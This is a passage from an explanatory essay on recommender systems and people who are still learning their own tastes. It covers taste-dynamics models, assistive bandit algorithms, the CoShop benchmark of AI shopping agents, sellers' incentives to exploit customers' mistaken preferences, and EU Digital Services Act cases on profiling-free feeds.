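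Even with the correction, the service still has to explore, as the listener does, because reweighting can't recover information the system never collected. If the service never plays folk to the listener, it has no folk ratings to reweight. If it has a 1% chance of playing folk, a single rating counts as a hundred, so a rating given on a bad evening can badly distort the system's estimates.

Reweighting also treats each reaction as accurate. If a displayed prediction has pulled a rating down from four stars to 3.3, the method will give the 3.3 its proper weight but won't restore the original four. If the listener skips folk because she wrongly expects to dislike it, reweighting will make a system that learns from clicks record that mistake more accurately. This kind of causal correction can reduce errors caused by what the system shows, but it can't determine whether the user has understood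 her own tastes.

### When enjoyment grows and then goes stale

An accurate reaction can also mislead a recommender if the person would come to feel differently with more exposure. In 2026, Samsun Knight, who teaches at the University of Toronto's business school, published a model of this in which tastes are no longer fixed. A listener's enjoyment of a style rises as she becomes familiar with it, peaks, falls as she tires of it, and recovers after a break.

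Many people took years to learn to enjoy hip-hop. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight argues that if an algorithm had controlled how people found music in 1978, it would have recommended early hip-hop to fans of disco and funk, then stopped when they showed little interest. Its prediction that they wouldn't listen would have been right. This is a thought experiment, and Knight notes that radio stations run by people were also reluctant to play the genre for years.

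One of the two ways a service can go wrong in the model is by judging its experiments too soon, even if it understands how tastes develop. Suppose jazz gives a listener 5 points of enjoyment a week, while folk would give her 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 points in its first five weeks. After four weeks, folk has given her 19 points and jazz would have given her 20. After five weeks, folk is ahead by 27 to 25. A service that evaluates its tests after four weeks will drop folk, even if it knows her enjoyment is still growing. Knight says platforms usually run tests for weeks or months, while tastes for whole genres take years or decades to develop.

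A service can also mistake familiarity for quality. Suppose the listener gets 7 points of enjoyment from jazz if she hears it every other evening, but only 4 if she hears it every evening. Folk gives her 3 points while it is unfamiliar and 7 once she is used to it. The service plays jazz every evening apart from a rare folk track. It records 4 points for jazz and 3 for folk, so it ranks jazz slightly higher and keeps playing it almost every evening.

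Both of the service's predictions are correct, and they will stay correct as long as it behaves this way. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium. If the service alternated the two genres, she would eventually get 7 points every evening instead of 4. The service never collects evidence of this because it would have to change its behaviour to do so. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that in Knight's model, a service with this error eventually stops exploring altogether.

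Dolan also describes a pattern that Knight calls "straddling". The service plays a good item until the listener is sick of it, and plays a poor one just often enough to confirm that it is poor. It moves between the two without detecting that a rest would make the good item enjoyable again.

### Why less accurate predictions can help

In the example, the service predicts 4 points for jazz and 3 for folk. If each prediction had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, folk would score higher on only about one evening in 400. With a standard deviation of 1 point, folk would score higher on about 24% of evenings. The listener would then hear enough folk to start getting used to it, and she would get breaks from jazz. With much larger errors, the service would choose almost at random, and in a real catalogue it would often play her music she would never come to like.

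Knight finds the same pattern in his model. Listeners' long-run welfare rises as predictions become somewhat less accurate, then falls as the errors grow too large. He checked the mathematics with 1,000 simulated trials. According to Dolan, the benefit is clearer with three or more items, because an accurate system never recommends an unfamiliar but potentially enjoyable one often enough for listeners to develop a taste for it.

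Random errors help in this model only because the service gives too much weight to short-term results or models its own influence incorrectly. A service with neither fault could schedule the rests and introductions without them. Knight similarly suggests that platforms evaluate their choices over longer periods, treat a user's familiarity as partly the result of their own past recommendations, and commit to more exploration than their tests seem to justify.

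The benefit also depends on tastes going stale and recovering. *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) studies a model in which a user's interest in an item rises every time she responds to it and falls every time she ignores it. Adding random noise to her interests doesn't stop them from drifting further and further. Even recommending items at random only slows the drift. The drift stays within limits if her interest sometimes resets, for example because she forgets about an item. In Knight's model, boredom and rest have a similar effect.

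No one has tested Knight's model on real listeners, and his simulated trials can't show that people's tastes follow the curve he assumes. The field study of electronic music doesn't settle this either, because it couldn't separate changes in listeners' tastes from corrections to their beliefs. Dolan notes that a full test would take years, which few companies would find practical.

If the curve is right, learning one's tastes is harder than with a fixed β. The listener who gets 3 points from her first folk tracks has judged them correctly. She can average ten such tracks and become very sure of the 3, yet be wrong about how much she would enjoy folk after a few months. Her early ratings would mislead the recommender in the same way. Asking her to predict and then rate each track wouldn't expose the problem, because her early predictions would be accurate.

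## Systems designed for users who are still learning their tastes

Some researchers assume that users are still learning what they like. In their models, a user's true tastes stay fixed and only her knowledge of them changes. Three papers from 2019 to 2022 developed this idea, and a 2026 benchmark tested whether AI shopping agents can help people who don't yet know what they want.

### Which car to test-drive

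*Recommending Products When Consumers Learn Their Preference Weights* (Dzyabura and Hauser, 2019) studies shoppers who change how much weight they give to each feature as they look at products. Someone who test-drives cars, for example, might find that she had undervalued trunk space and overvalued sunroofs. Each test drive changes how much she expects to like every other car with those features.

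Suppose a car buyer expects a sunroof to be worth 3 points to her and a large trunk 2, but the sunroof is really worth 2.5 and the trunk 4. She has time for one test drive and must choose between a car with a sunroof and a car with a large trunk. If she drives the sunroof car, which looks like the better match, she learns that the sunroof is worth 2.5. That is still more than she expects from the trunk, so she buys the sunroof car. If she drives the other car, she learns that the trunk is worth 4, buys that car and ends up 1.5 points better off. The best recommendation is therefore the car with the large trunk, even though she ranked it second.

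If she had been right about the trunk, she would have bought the sunroof car anyway and lost only the time the drive took. But the recommender needs evidence that she undervalues trunks, such as data on what similar buyers came to value.

### A machine that helps someone choose

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a machine that chooses for a person over many rounds. In each round, the person asks for one of several options, the machine picks that option or a different one, and only the person finds out how rewarding it was. A music service is in a similar position when a listener asks for jazz and the service decides what to play.

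Suppose a user usually asks for the option that has given her the highest average reward so far. Chan and colleagues prove that a machine can then bring her average regret per round down to zero in the long run. The machine tries every option on a fixed schedule, whatever she asks for, and in all other rounds it picks the option she has requested most often. The trials never stop, but they take up a shrinking share of the rounds. The schedule prevents the hot stove effect, because a bad first result no longer ends the trials. Following her most frequent request filters out her occasional odd choices.

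Without the schedule, the machine can fail. Always playing the most frequent request works for a listener who knows her tastes and sometimes asks for the wrong thing. But another listener may know what jazz is worth to her, while her first folk track happened to be a poor one. She keeps asking for jazz and the machine keeps playing it, so she never learns whether she would prefer folk. Chan and colleagues prove that a learner and a machine can get stuck this way, so that the average loss never reaches zero.

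They also trained assistants for several simulated ways of choosing. Each simulated person had 50 rounds and four options, which gave either one point or nothing, with unknown probabilities. The table shows how many points the assistant added or removed.

| How the person chooses | Assistant designed for this kind of learner | Assistant that assumes she knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 |
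| Repeats after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options she is unsure about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Plans almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Treating a learner as someone who already knew her tastes usually did more harm than leaving her alone. Modelling the wrong kind of learning could also do harm. The test covered six kinds of people, including people who already knew their tastes, and the assistant designed for near-perfect planners reduced the earnings of five of them. The assistant designed for the first kind of learner in the table helped all four kinds that had room to improve. All the people were simulated, so the results don't show which assistant would suit real people.

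People who repeat an option after a win and switch after a loss gained the most. On their own, they never settle on the best option. But each request reveals whether the last option won, so the machine can learn which option is best for them. In theory, the pair can do as well as the best possible learner who sees every payoff. The machine learns less from a more careful learner's requests, because one bad result rarely changes her mind. By the same logic, a listener's immediate skip or replay could help a service more than a considered choice, if it reflects how much she enjoyed the track.

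In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) gave the machine, as well as the person, access to the payoffs, so it could correct for people who avoid risk too much. A recommender rarely has that information.

In another version of the problem, Chan and colleagues made the assistant choose between acting itself and letting the person act. The assistants they trained tended to try the options evenly at first so that the person could learn about them, then observe what the person picked, and finally stick with the option that seemed best. Assistants designed for people who already knew their tastes skipped the first stage.

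### Waiting until her choices are reliable

In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) designed a recommender for users who are still learning their tastes. In each round, it shows a user two items. She picks one, mainly based on how much she expects to enjoy it, then tries it and revises her estimates. The only feedback the system gets is which item she picked. Her estimates become reliable only for items that resemble those she has tried.

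The system has no access to her estimates, but it has a record of what she has consumed. It uses this record to build a version of her co-occurrence matrix and calculate how wrong she might be about any two items. It also needs cautious guesses about how much she knew at the start and how quickly she learns.

Suppose a recommender system has established only that a folk track is worth between 3 points less and 3 points more to a listener than a jazz track, and she picks jazz. If she has heard so little folk that her estimate of the difference could be off by 2 points, her choice rules out only the possibility that the folk track is worth over 2 points more to her, which is about 17% of the range. If her estimate could be off by only half a point, the same choice rules out about 42%. Letting her hear more folk first therefore makes her later choices more informative.

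The algorithm works as follows:

1. It keeps a region of all the tastes she might plausibly have and looks for two items whose comparison would narrow the region where it is widest.
2. It calculates how unreliable her choice between them could be. If the margin of error is small enough, it shows her the items and removes the tastes that her choice rules out.
3. If the margin is too large, it shows her a different pair that gives her experience where she has least. It doesn't use this choice to narrow the region.
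4. After a set number of rounds, it stops experimenting and recommends the item that best fits its estimate of her tastes.

The third step is why the system shows varied items early on. Both items in the pair mix her most familiar pattern of consumption with her least familiar one, which is the direction a correlation-breaking bundle follows. The items depart from the familiar pattern in opposite directions along the unfamiliar one, so she learns about the unfamiliar pattern whichever item she picks. If the system offered folk next to jazz, she could keep choosing jazz and learn nothing about folk.

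Yao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, total regret grows no faster than roughly

d² × T^(1/2 + γ)

Here d is the number of attributes, T is the number of rounds, and γ is higher if the user learns more slowly or chooses more erratically. If γ is close to 0, running 100 times as many rounds raises this limit about tenfold, so the average loss per round falls. If γ is 0.2, the limit rises about 25-fold. As γ approaches 0.5, it rises almost 100-fold and the guarantee becomes useless. They also prove that no system in this setting can keep the total loss from growing at least in proportion to √T.

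In simulations, the algorithm had lower regret than three established methods. Two of them, Doubler and Sparring, treat a user's errors as random noise that averages out. They failed because a learner's errors depend on what she has consumed. The third, Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, compares its current choice with a similar item and switches if the user prefers the new one. It performed better with experienced users, but did badly when a user had little experience of some kinds of item, because it had no way of giving her more experience of them.

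The algorithm would be hard to use in practice. It needs a catalogue with items close to almost any mix of attributes, and its experimental phase grows with the square of the number of attributes. With the setting Yao and colleagues used in their comparisons, this phase lasts 625 rounds out of 10,000 if items have 5 attributes. With 50 attributes, it would not end for anyone who made fewer than about 390,000 choices.

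Instacart's *Personalizing Recommendations for a Learning User* describes another two-phase algorithm, for grocery shopping. In the first phase, the system presents every option and stops recommending any that the user rejects. This is safe if she gives unfamiliar products the benefit of the doubt, so that she rejects only what she is confident she dislikes. But if she rejects a product because of a mistaken belief, the system stops recommending it, even though trying it could have corrected her.

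### Shoppers without a preference yet

A shopper may also have no opinion about a feature because she has never heard of it. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who doesn't know that tread depth affects where she can walk safely. An AI shopping agent, which talks to the user and searches a catalogue for her, can't find out what tread she wants just by asking, so it first has to help her form a preference.

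Their model of such a user is called COPREF. She has a target item that would suit her, and her preferences are that item's features. At first she is aware of only a few of them. She becomes aware of others when the agent does something that fits the kind of feature:

- For a *search feature*, such as size, a question is enough.
- For an *experience feature*, she needs to see an example. This differs from Rafieian and Zuo's use of the term, for features that a viewer discovers only by watching the film.
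- For a *credence feature*, she needs an explanation, for instance of how two fabrics differ.

Examples and explanations also work for search features. Which features belong to which kind varies from person to person.

To check the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. Participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. These results don't show whether people would have enjoyed wearing the sweater they described.

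### Testing AI agents on CoShop

Saracay and colleagues turned the model into a benchmark called CoShop, with 100 simulated users for each of clothing, films and books. Each user is based on a real person. The target is the last item of clothing that person bought, or the last film or book they rated at least four stars out of five. A language model writes each user's replies, using only the preferences that user has formed so far.

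The agent has up to five turns of conversation, during which it can ask 20 questions and show ten items. It then searches the catalogue and recommends five items, and the user picks one. The agent succeeds only if she picks the target, so it must both find the item and help her recognise it.

The table shows the success rates of five language models, in percent. For clothing, it also includes two easier tests, one where the agent received every preference at the start and one where the user could answer any question.

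| Model | Clothing: all preferences given | Clothing: user can answer anything | Clothing: COPREF user | Films: COPREF user | Books: COPREF user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2 | 97 | 84 | 56 | 21 | 6 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 86 | 68 | 42 | 46 | 20 |
| claude-sonnet-4.6 | 98 | 70 | 37 | 35 | 11 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 98 | 55 | 33 | 15 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92 | 45 | 26 | 23 | 8 |

For clothing, every model did much worse when users still had to form preferences. The pattern is less clear elsewhere. On films, for example, gpt-oss-120b succeeded with 23% of COPREF users but only 14% of users who could answer anything. Technical failures also affected the easier tests. When claude-haiku-4.5 received every preference for a film or book, it exceeded its text-length limit in 96 of 100 runs. Stronger models have come out since, so the results are better evidence of how these models went wrong than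 of what agents can do now.

The main problem was that users learned too little about what they wanted. On average, users became aware of no more than 54% of their preferences with any model in any of the three catalogues. With gpt-5.2 and clothing, the target was missing from the five recommendations in 35% of cases, and in another 9% it was included but the user picked something else. Some reports left out or misstated features, and some users hadn't formed the preferences they needed to tell the items apart. When Saracay and colleagues gave users complete descriptions and full knowledge of their preferences, the users picked the target more often than the agents had ranked it first.

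### What the agents did instead

The agents mostly asked questions. gpt-5.2 typically asked nine per conversation, and a fifth of those were requests to confirm things users had already said. One user wanted a plain black T-shirt, and the conversation turned to versions with a floral print. The agent then asked eight questions about whether the user was "still set on" earlier requirements, such as no hood and no lining. gpt-5.2 also ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, leaving most of its effort for the catalogue search.

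Agents often showed examples, but users learned less from these than they could have. In 47% of its conversations, claude-haiku-4.5 described items that weren't in the catalogue. In 35% of its conversations, gpt-4.1-mini responded to a request for more detail by repeating features the user already knew. None of the models explained technical features without being asked, although their instructions said some users would need explanations.

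When Saracay and colleagues replaced gpt-4.1-mini's descriptions with ones that listed every feature in the catalogue, its average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. They also gave agents access to the user's past purchases or ratings, but both models they tried this with scored lower on all three catalogues.

Training may help too. Saracay and colleagues describe another 2026 project, *DiscoverLLM*, in which Kim and others trained agents on simulated users whose preferences form a hierarchy. The training made real users more satisfied, but this doesn't show whether they had learned what suits them.

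### How one shopper found a dress

Saracay and colleagues publish one dialogue in which gpt-5.2, allowed ten turns instead of five, finds the right dress for a simulated shopper. The target is a plain black cotton A-line dress with a frilled collar and a gathered waist, costing less than $40. The paper lists 31 preferences that the shopper could form about it. At the start she is aware of four: she wants a dress, an A-line shape, no hood and no pockets.

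The agent asks the simulated user eight questions before it looks at the catalogue. Answering them, she realises she wants a casual, plain black dress. She says she has no budget in mind, because price is an experience feature for her and she hasn't seen any dresses yet. She should have been able to name the neckline she wanted, but the simulation failed to match the question to that preference.

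One of the questions mentions fabrics the shopper doesn't understand, so she asks for an explanation. The agent describes several, and she realises that she wants cotton. Elsewhere the paper says that no model helped users form preferences about credence features. Fabric is a credence feature for this shopper, but the agent helped her form a preference because she asked about it.

The agent then spends the last five of its 20 turns on more questions, several of which repeat earlier ones about pockets and price. She learns nothing new from them and is still aware of only eight preferences.

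Finally, the agent searches the catalogue and shows her six black dresses. None is right, but seeing them makes her aware of six more preferences, including the collar, the gathered waist and the price limit. The agent searches again using what she has said and shows her three more dresses, one of which is the target. By the end she is aware of 17 preferences. She learned nine of them from the two rounds of examples, three from the 20 questions and one from the explanation.

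With the same shopper, claude-sonnet-4.6 asked questions and explained fabrics but never showed her a dress, and it failed to find the target. Its final summary listed "no strong preference" for her budget and the dress's fastening. She had preferences about both but hadn't learned them yet, so the agent had mistaken her uncertainty for indifference.

### Missing preferences and mistaken ones

The simulated users are in some ways easier to help than real people, because they form a preference after one suitable example or explanation and never forget it or change their minds. The simulation is also unreliable. When Saracay and colleagues checked 50 questions, the program's labels for which features each question concerned matched people's only 74% of the time. In her last message, the shopper also asks whether the dress has any stretch, "which I'd like", although her recorded preference is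 for none.

A more important limitation is that COPREF users can lack a preference but never have a wrong one. They only ever come to want features of the target, so a misleading sales pitch can't give them a preference that doesn't suit them. For clothing, the target is also only an item that a real person bought, and she may have been disappointed when she wore it.

A missing preference is easier for an agent to detect than a mistaken one. A listener who has never heard folk will say she doesn't know whether she likes it, but one who wrongly rates it at 4 points will say she prefers jazz, and may sound sure of it. CoShop instructs its agents to treat confident, direct answers as a sign of a settled preference. This is sensible for COPREF users, but it would lead an agent to accept the second listener's mistake.

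An example or an explanation can teach someone what she doesn't know about a product, but if she is wrong about her own tastes, she usually has to try something she expects not to like to correct the mistake. When a shopper asks for a sunroof, Dzyabura and Hauser's recommender might suggest that she test-drive the car with the large trunk, while an agent that searched only for what she asked for would keep offering her cars with sunroofs.

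CoShop could test for this by having some users start out with a false belief, such as that they dislike collars, that they could correct only by wearing a dress with one. An agent would then have to persuade the user to try on a dress she had asked not to see, but accept her answer if she still disliked it.

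## When a seller profits from a customer's mistaken tastes

A shop could persuade a customer to try on a dress she had asked not to see, but it has a financial reason to do so only if it would earn more once she knows what suits her. Sometimes it earns more if she stays wrong about her tastes.

### What a mistake costs each side

Suppose a shop is the only seller of two goods, which cost it nothing to make. Good one is truly worth 1.0 to a customer and good two is worth 0.8, measured in money, but she estimates their worth at 0.7 and 0.9. The shop knows her estimates and charges whatever she thinks a good is worth, so it sells her good two for 0.9. She gets 0.8 of enjoyment and ends up 0.1 worse off than if she had bought nothing. If she had known her tastes, the shop would have sold her good one for 1.0 and she would have broken even. Her mistake therefore leaves her and the shop each 0.1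 worse off.

If she had estimated that good two was worth 1.2 to her, the shop would have charged 1.2. She would have lost 0.4, and the shop would have earned 0.2 more than it could from a customer who knew her own tastes.

Della Lena and colleagues split these changes into two parts. The price effect is what would happen if the seller kept selling the bundle that suits her true tastes but charged what she mistakenly thinks it is worth. The bundle effect comes from selling her a different bundle. Write x(β) for the bundle the seller would choose if she knew her tastes, Δx for the change in the bundle caused by her mistake, and c for the cost of each good. Then

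change in customer's surplus = −x(β)·(β̂ − β) − Δx·(β̂ − β)

change in profit = x(β)·(β̂ − β) + Δx·(β̂ − c)

In each line, the first term is the price effect and the second is the bundle effect.

| | Customer, good two estimated at 0.9 | Shop | Customer, good two estimated at 1.2 | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price effect | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Bundle effect | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
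| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

The price effects cancel because the customer pays what the seller receives, so the two lines sum to Δx·(β − c). This sum can't be positive, because x(β) is the bundle with the highest true value after costs. Here it is −0.2 in both cases, because she gets a good worth 0.8 instead of one worth 1.0.

A mistake that doesn't change what the customer buys only moves money between her and the shop. If she estimated good one at 0.9 and good two at 0.6, she would get good one at a discount of 0.1. The shop would then gain at her expense by correcting her, because it can charge each customer everything she is willing to pay. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee, however, keeps the benefit when she discovers that she likes folk.

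### When correcting her pays

Della Lena and colleagues model a monopolist who sells to the same customer twice, to find out when a seller would correct a customer's mistake about her tastes. The first sale changes her beliefs, and the second earns the seller whatever she then believes a good is worth, minus its cost. Proposition 6 assumes that the seller knows both her tastes and her estimates of them, cares mostly about the second sale, and can teach her a lot with the first.

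The seller compares the margin on the customer's favourite good, at the price she would pay now, with the highest margin any good would earn if she knew its true value. If the second margin is larger, the seller uses the first sale to teach her about that good. If the first is larger, the seller preserves her opinion of the favourite. When the favourite is also the best good, the seller keeps selling it, but if she overrates it, the seller may start with a bundle that hides its faults.

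In the example, good one would earn the shop 1.0 and her favourite earns it 0.9, so the proposition predicts that the shop will correct her. If she instead estimated good two's value at 1.2, the proposition predicts that the shop would protect the mistake. It could do so by selling her good one first, for 0.7, so that she learns nothing about good two before she pays 1.2 for it.

The rule is too simple because the shop can also make the mistake worse. The table uses the earlier estimates of 0.7 and 0.9, with no noise and a customer who is equally unsure about both goods, has never had them together and gives her old opinions almost no weight.

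| First sale | First price | Estimates afterwards (good one, good two) | Second price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good one | 0.70 | 1.00, 0.90 | 1.00, for good one |
| Good two | 0.90 | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.80, for good two |
| A quarter of good one, three quarters of good two | 0.85 | 0.70, 0.90 | 0.90, for good two |
| Half of each | 0.80 | 0.80, 1.00 | 1.00, for good two |

The half-and-half bundle is worth 0.1 more to her than she expected. She can't tell which good made the difference, so she raises her estimate of each good's value by 0.1. The shop then sells her good two for 1.0, although it is worth only 0.8 to her. This plan earns the shop 0.1 more in total than teaching her about good one, so Proposition 6 doesn't hold in this case. If the shop could sell only one good at a time, it would do better to correct her, as long as it cared more about the second sale than the first.

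She also takes longer to correct her mistake if she holds on to her opinions. If she gave her old estimate of good one as much weight as a new trial, one purchase would raise it only to 0.85, and she would still prefer good two.

Della Lena and colleagues describe the two-period limit as a simplification and expect similar trade-offs over more periods. But the more often the shop sells to the same customer, the more reason it has to correct her mistake. A bundle that doesn't disappoint her can't sell for more than it is really worth to her, which here is at most 1.0. To earn more, the shop has to disappoint her, and she learns from that. Once she knows what good one is worth, the shop can charge 1.0 for it every time. Leaving her mistaken is most profitable when the most profitable sale is also the last, or when she learns slowly.

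### When the seller doesn't know her tastes

A seller who knows neither her tastes nor her estimates can't compare these margins. In Proposition 7, such a seller offers the same bundle twice and initially expects every good to be equally profitable. It has only a general expectation that customers will be disappointed or pleased. After the first sale, the price she will pay for the bundle changes by a fraction of her surprise:

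x·Wx / (1 + x·Wx)

The fraction is smaller for bundles the listener knows well. For a listener who has heard one folk track, one jazz track and one playlist with both, it is 1/4 for the popularity-biased bundle, 2/5 for a single track and 1/2 for the correlation-breaking bundle. If the seller expects a surprise of −0.2, the price of the popularity-biased bundle falls by 0.05 and that of the correlation-breaking bundle falls by 0.10. If the seller expects +0.2, the prices rise by the same amounts. A pessimistic seller therefore offers the listener what she already knows, while an optimistic seller offers her something different.

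The result relies on the seller expecting the same surprise from every bundle, but in the rest of the model surprises add up. If each whole track of either genre is likely to disappoint her by 0.1, a bundle with 0.71 of each will disappoint her by 0.14. The price of this familiar bundle still falls less than that of a single track, but only slightly (0.035 compared with 0.040). The correlation-breaking bundle contains a negative amount of one genre, so the two expected surprises cancel and an optimistic seller would gain nothing from it.

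### Internet Explorer and Office

Della Lena and colleagues use Microsoft to illustrate both strategies. In the late 1990s, Microsoft installed Internet Explorer with Windows and made it the default browser. They suggest that this slowed learning because users had less experience of rivals such as Netscape Navigator and judged the browser as part of the whole system. Many people bought Office for Word and undervalued Excel and PowerPoint, but having those programs on their computers gave buyers a chance to discover that they were useful.

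The Internet Explorer example fits the first explanation better than the second. Someone who never opens Netscape can't learn whether she would prefer it. But a user can notice that a browser is slow without blaming Windows, so it is less clear that bundling confused her about the browser's quality. Many people may also have kept the default because changing it was a nuisance, even if they knew they would prefer another browser.

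The Office example has a similar problem. People may have come to value Excel because they had underestimated it, because they got better at using it, or because their colleagues sent them spreadsheets. Della Lena and colleagues offer no data on what users expected from any of these programs or how much they enjoyed them. The examples do show that we can't tell from bundling alone whether a company is hiding its customers' mistake or correcting it.

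### Products whose faults take time to appear

In the model of Della Lena and colleagues, trying one good at a time is a reliable way to learn. This method can fail if early experiences are unusually good. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) studies "glossy" products, which are poor but seem fine for a while. One of its examples is a mobile game that attracts players with sophisticated graphics and lets them win early on.

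In the model, a platform offers a user one product at a time. A good product is worth 1 to her and a bad one 0. Good products never produce bad news. An ordinary bad product produces it at a steady rate, but a glossy bad one produces none until the gloss wears off. The user knows that glossy products exist, so she becomes only gradually more confident that a product is good while no bad news arrives. The platform charges her a price equal to the probability she assigns to the product being good.

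Suppose a customer thinks each of two products has a 50% chance of being good, and half of all bad products are glossy, meaning that their faults are hidden. The platform has learned from similar users that one of the two is glossy and the other isn't, so the one without gloss has a 67% chance of being good and a 33% chance of eventually disappointing her. The glossy one is certainly bad, but if its gloss lasts, it won't disappoint her. Her confidence that it is good will then rise from 50% towards 67%, and the price will rise too. The platform therefore earns more by offering her the worthless product first.

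If the gloss wears off quickly, she will soon find out and stop paying, so the platform earns more by steering her towards the other product. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform's knowledge makes users better off on average when gloss is short-lived enough, and worse off when it lasts long enough. The platform's profits rise in both cases.

Offering more products can add to the harm. With the same numbers, each product has a 25% chance of being glossy, so the chance that the platform has at least one glossy product is 44% with two products and 94% with ten. Acemoglu and colleagues show that adding products makes users worse off if gloss is long-lasting, users start with similar opinions of all the products, and the platform already offers enough products.

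These results hold only if the user doesn't realise what the platform knows. If she did, she could treat any offer other than her current favourite as a trick. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the platform then couldn't use its information against her. It couldn't use the information to help her either.

### Recommendations that are wrong on purpose

A seller can profit from bad recommendations even when customers correctly judge how reliable the recommendations are. Peitz and Sobolev (2025), in *Inflated Recommendations*, model a firm that knows whether its product suits each customer but has to charge everyone the same price. "Flexible" customers all value the product equally, while "picky" ones either love or dislike it and can't tell which before buying.

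Suppose a firm has 100 customers, of whom 60 are flexible and 40 are picky. Its product costs 75 to supply and is worth 90 to each flexible customer. The product suits half of the picky customers, and is worth 110 to those it suits and 30 to the rest. If the firm charges 90 and, among picky customers, recommends the product only to those it suits, it sells 80 units and makes a profit of 1,200. Each picky customer who buys gains 20.

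The firm can earn more by also recommending the product to a third of the picky customers it doesn't suit. A picky customer who gets a recommendation now has a 75% chance of a good match, so she values the product at 0.75 × 110 + 0.25 × 30 = 90 and still buys it. Profit rises to 1,300. Picky buyers as a group now gain nothing, because those with a bad match each pay 90 for something worth 30 to them, and their losses cancel out the gains of the rest.

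She at least learns that the product doesn't suit her. That knowledge might be useful in a longer relationship, but the model ends with the purchase.

A ban on such recommendations can help or backfire. With 40 picky customers, the firm would return to honest recommendations at a price of 90, and total welfare would rise from 1,300 to 1,600. With 55 picky customers, the firm would raise its price to 110 and send flexible customers to a less convenient sales channel. If the inconvenience costs each of them 10, total welfare would fall from 1,225 to about 1,188. Peitz and Sobolev find that a ban can also backfire when one company makes the recommendations and another sets the price.

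### Competition and leaving

Della Lena and colleagues leave competition to future research, but the example with two goods suggests that it would lower prices without necessarily correcting mistakes. If many shops sold both goods, competition would push the prices down to cost, which is zero. The customer would no longer overpay, but she would still choose good two because she thinks it is better, and so would get 0.8 instead of 1.0.

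A shop might give her a free sample of good one to change her mind. She would then value good one at 1.0, and she could get good two, which she values at 0.9, for free. If the shop were the only seller of good one, it could therefore charge her up to 0.1 for it. If its rivals also sold good one, they could undercut the shop without having paid for the sample. Competition gives a company a reason to teach customers about their tastes only if the company can keep some of the benefit.

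Being able to leave protects a customer if she notices that something is wrong, but not while a bundle turns out as she expected or a glossy product has yet to disappoint her. It helps more in Peitz and Sobolev's model. If customers can get a recommendation from one company and then buy directly from the seller, the recommending company has to give more reliable advice to keep their business, and inflated recommendations become less common.

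Acemoglu and colleagues suggest making it easier for new platforms to enter the market if they can credibly commit to using data differently. They also suggest limiting what platforms collect and telling users how platforms use it. Limits on data would prevent the harm from long-lasting gloss, but users would also lose the benefit they get from short-lived gloss.

### The right to a feed without profiling

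Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one option for each of their recommender systems that is not based on profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as automatically processing personal data to assess someone, for example to predict her interests. The article doesn't specify what should replace the profile, and it doesn't require the alternative to be the default. Under Article 27, users must be able to reach the choice directly and easily from the place where the recommendations appear.

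Much of the dispute so far has been over how easily users can find this option and keep it switched on. In a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the Amsterdam District Court ruled on 2 October 2025 that Meta had broken the law by failing to preserve users' choice of a chronological feed (Golunova, 2025). Facebook and Instagram went back to the profiled feed when users reopened the app or moved to another section. The court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choice in place and make the option easier to find.

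Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, although about 4% of users got them later. In March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). Meta had by then withdrawn its challenge to the finding that it broke the law, but said it would contest the finding in separate proceedings. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. It also notes that, as of July 2026, the European Commission had issued no official interpretation of how platforms should design the choice.

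In *Zugänglichkeit von De-Personalisierungsoptionen und Meldeverfahren auf sehr großen Online-Plattformen* (2026), the German court OLG Bamberg ruled on a video site that Heise's *Higher Regional Court of Bamberg* identifies as TikTok. To switch off personalisation on the website, users had to right-click on a video and choose "manage feeds". The option was missing from both the account settings and the menu that appeared over each video. The court ordered the company to stop making this the only way to switch off personalisation, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. TikTok has appealed (Brandstätter, 2026, *TikTok appeals German ruling on recommender system under EU Digital Services Act*).

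Another German court partly upheld a complaint against Amazon in August 2026. But it rejected the claim about profiling-free recommendations for people who aren't logged in, according to Brandstätter (2026).

The European Commission has taken a different approach to TikTok, challenging the personalised feed itself. Its preliminary view, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (6 November 2026), is that the feed recommends more and more of whatever a user interacts with, which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the case rests on Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. These duties could also protect people who never change their settings, but the case concerns harm to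 mental health, not whether users learn their tastes.

### Would users learn more from it?

A feed without profiling removes one cause of lasting mistakes. If a listener skips two folk tracks, the service can't use those skips to predict that she dislikes folk and stop playing it. Whether she hears more folk than before depends on how the service fills the feed instead.

A chronological feed shows a listener the latest posts from accounts she follows. If she follows only jazz musicians because she wrongly thinks she dislikes folk, the feed will preserve her mistake even without a recommendation algorithm. A profiled feed might do better, since it could recommend folk because similar listeners enjoy it.

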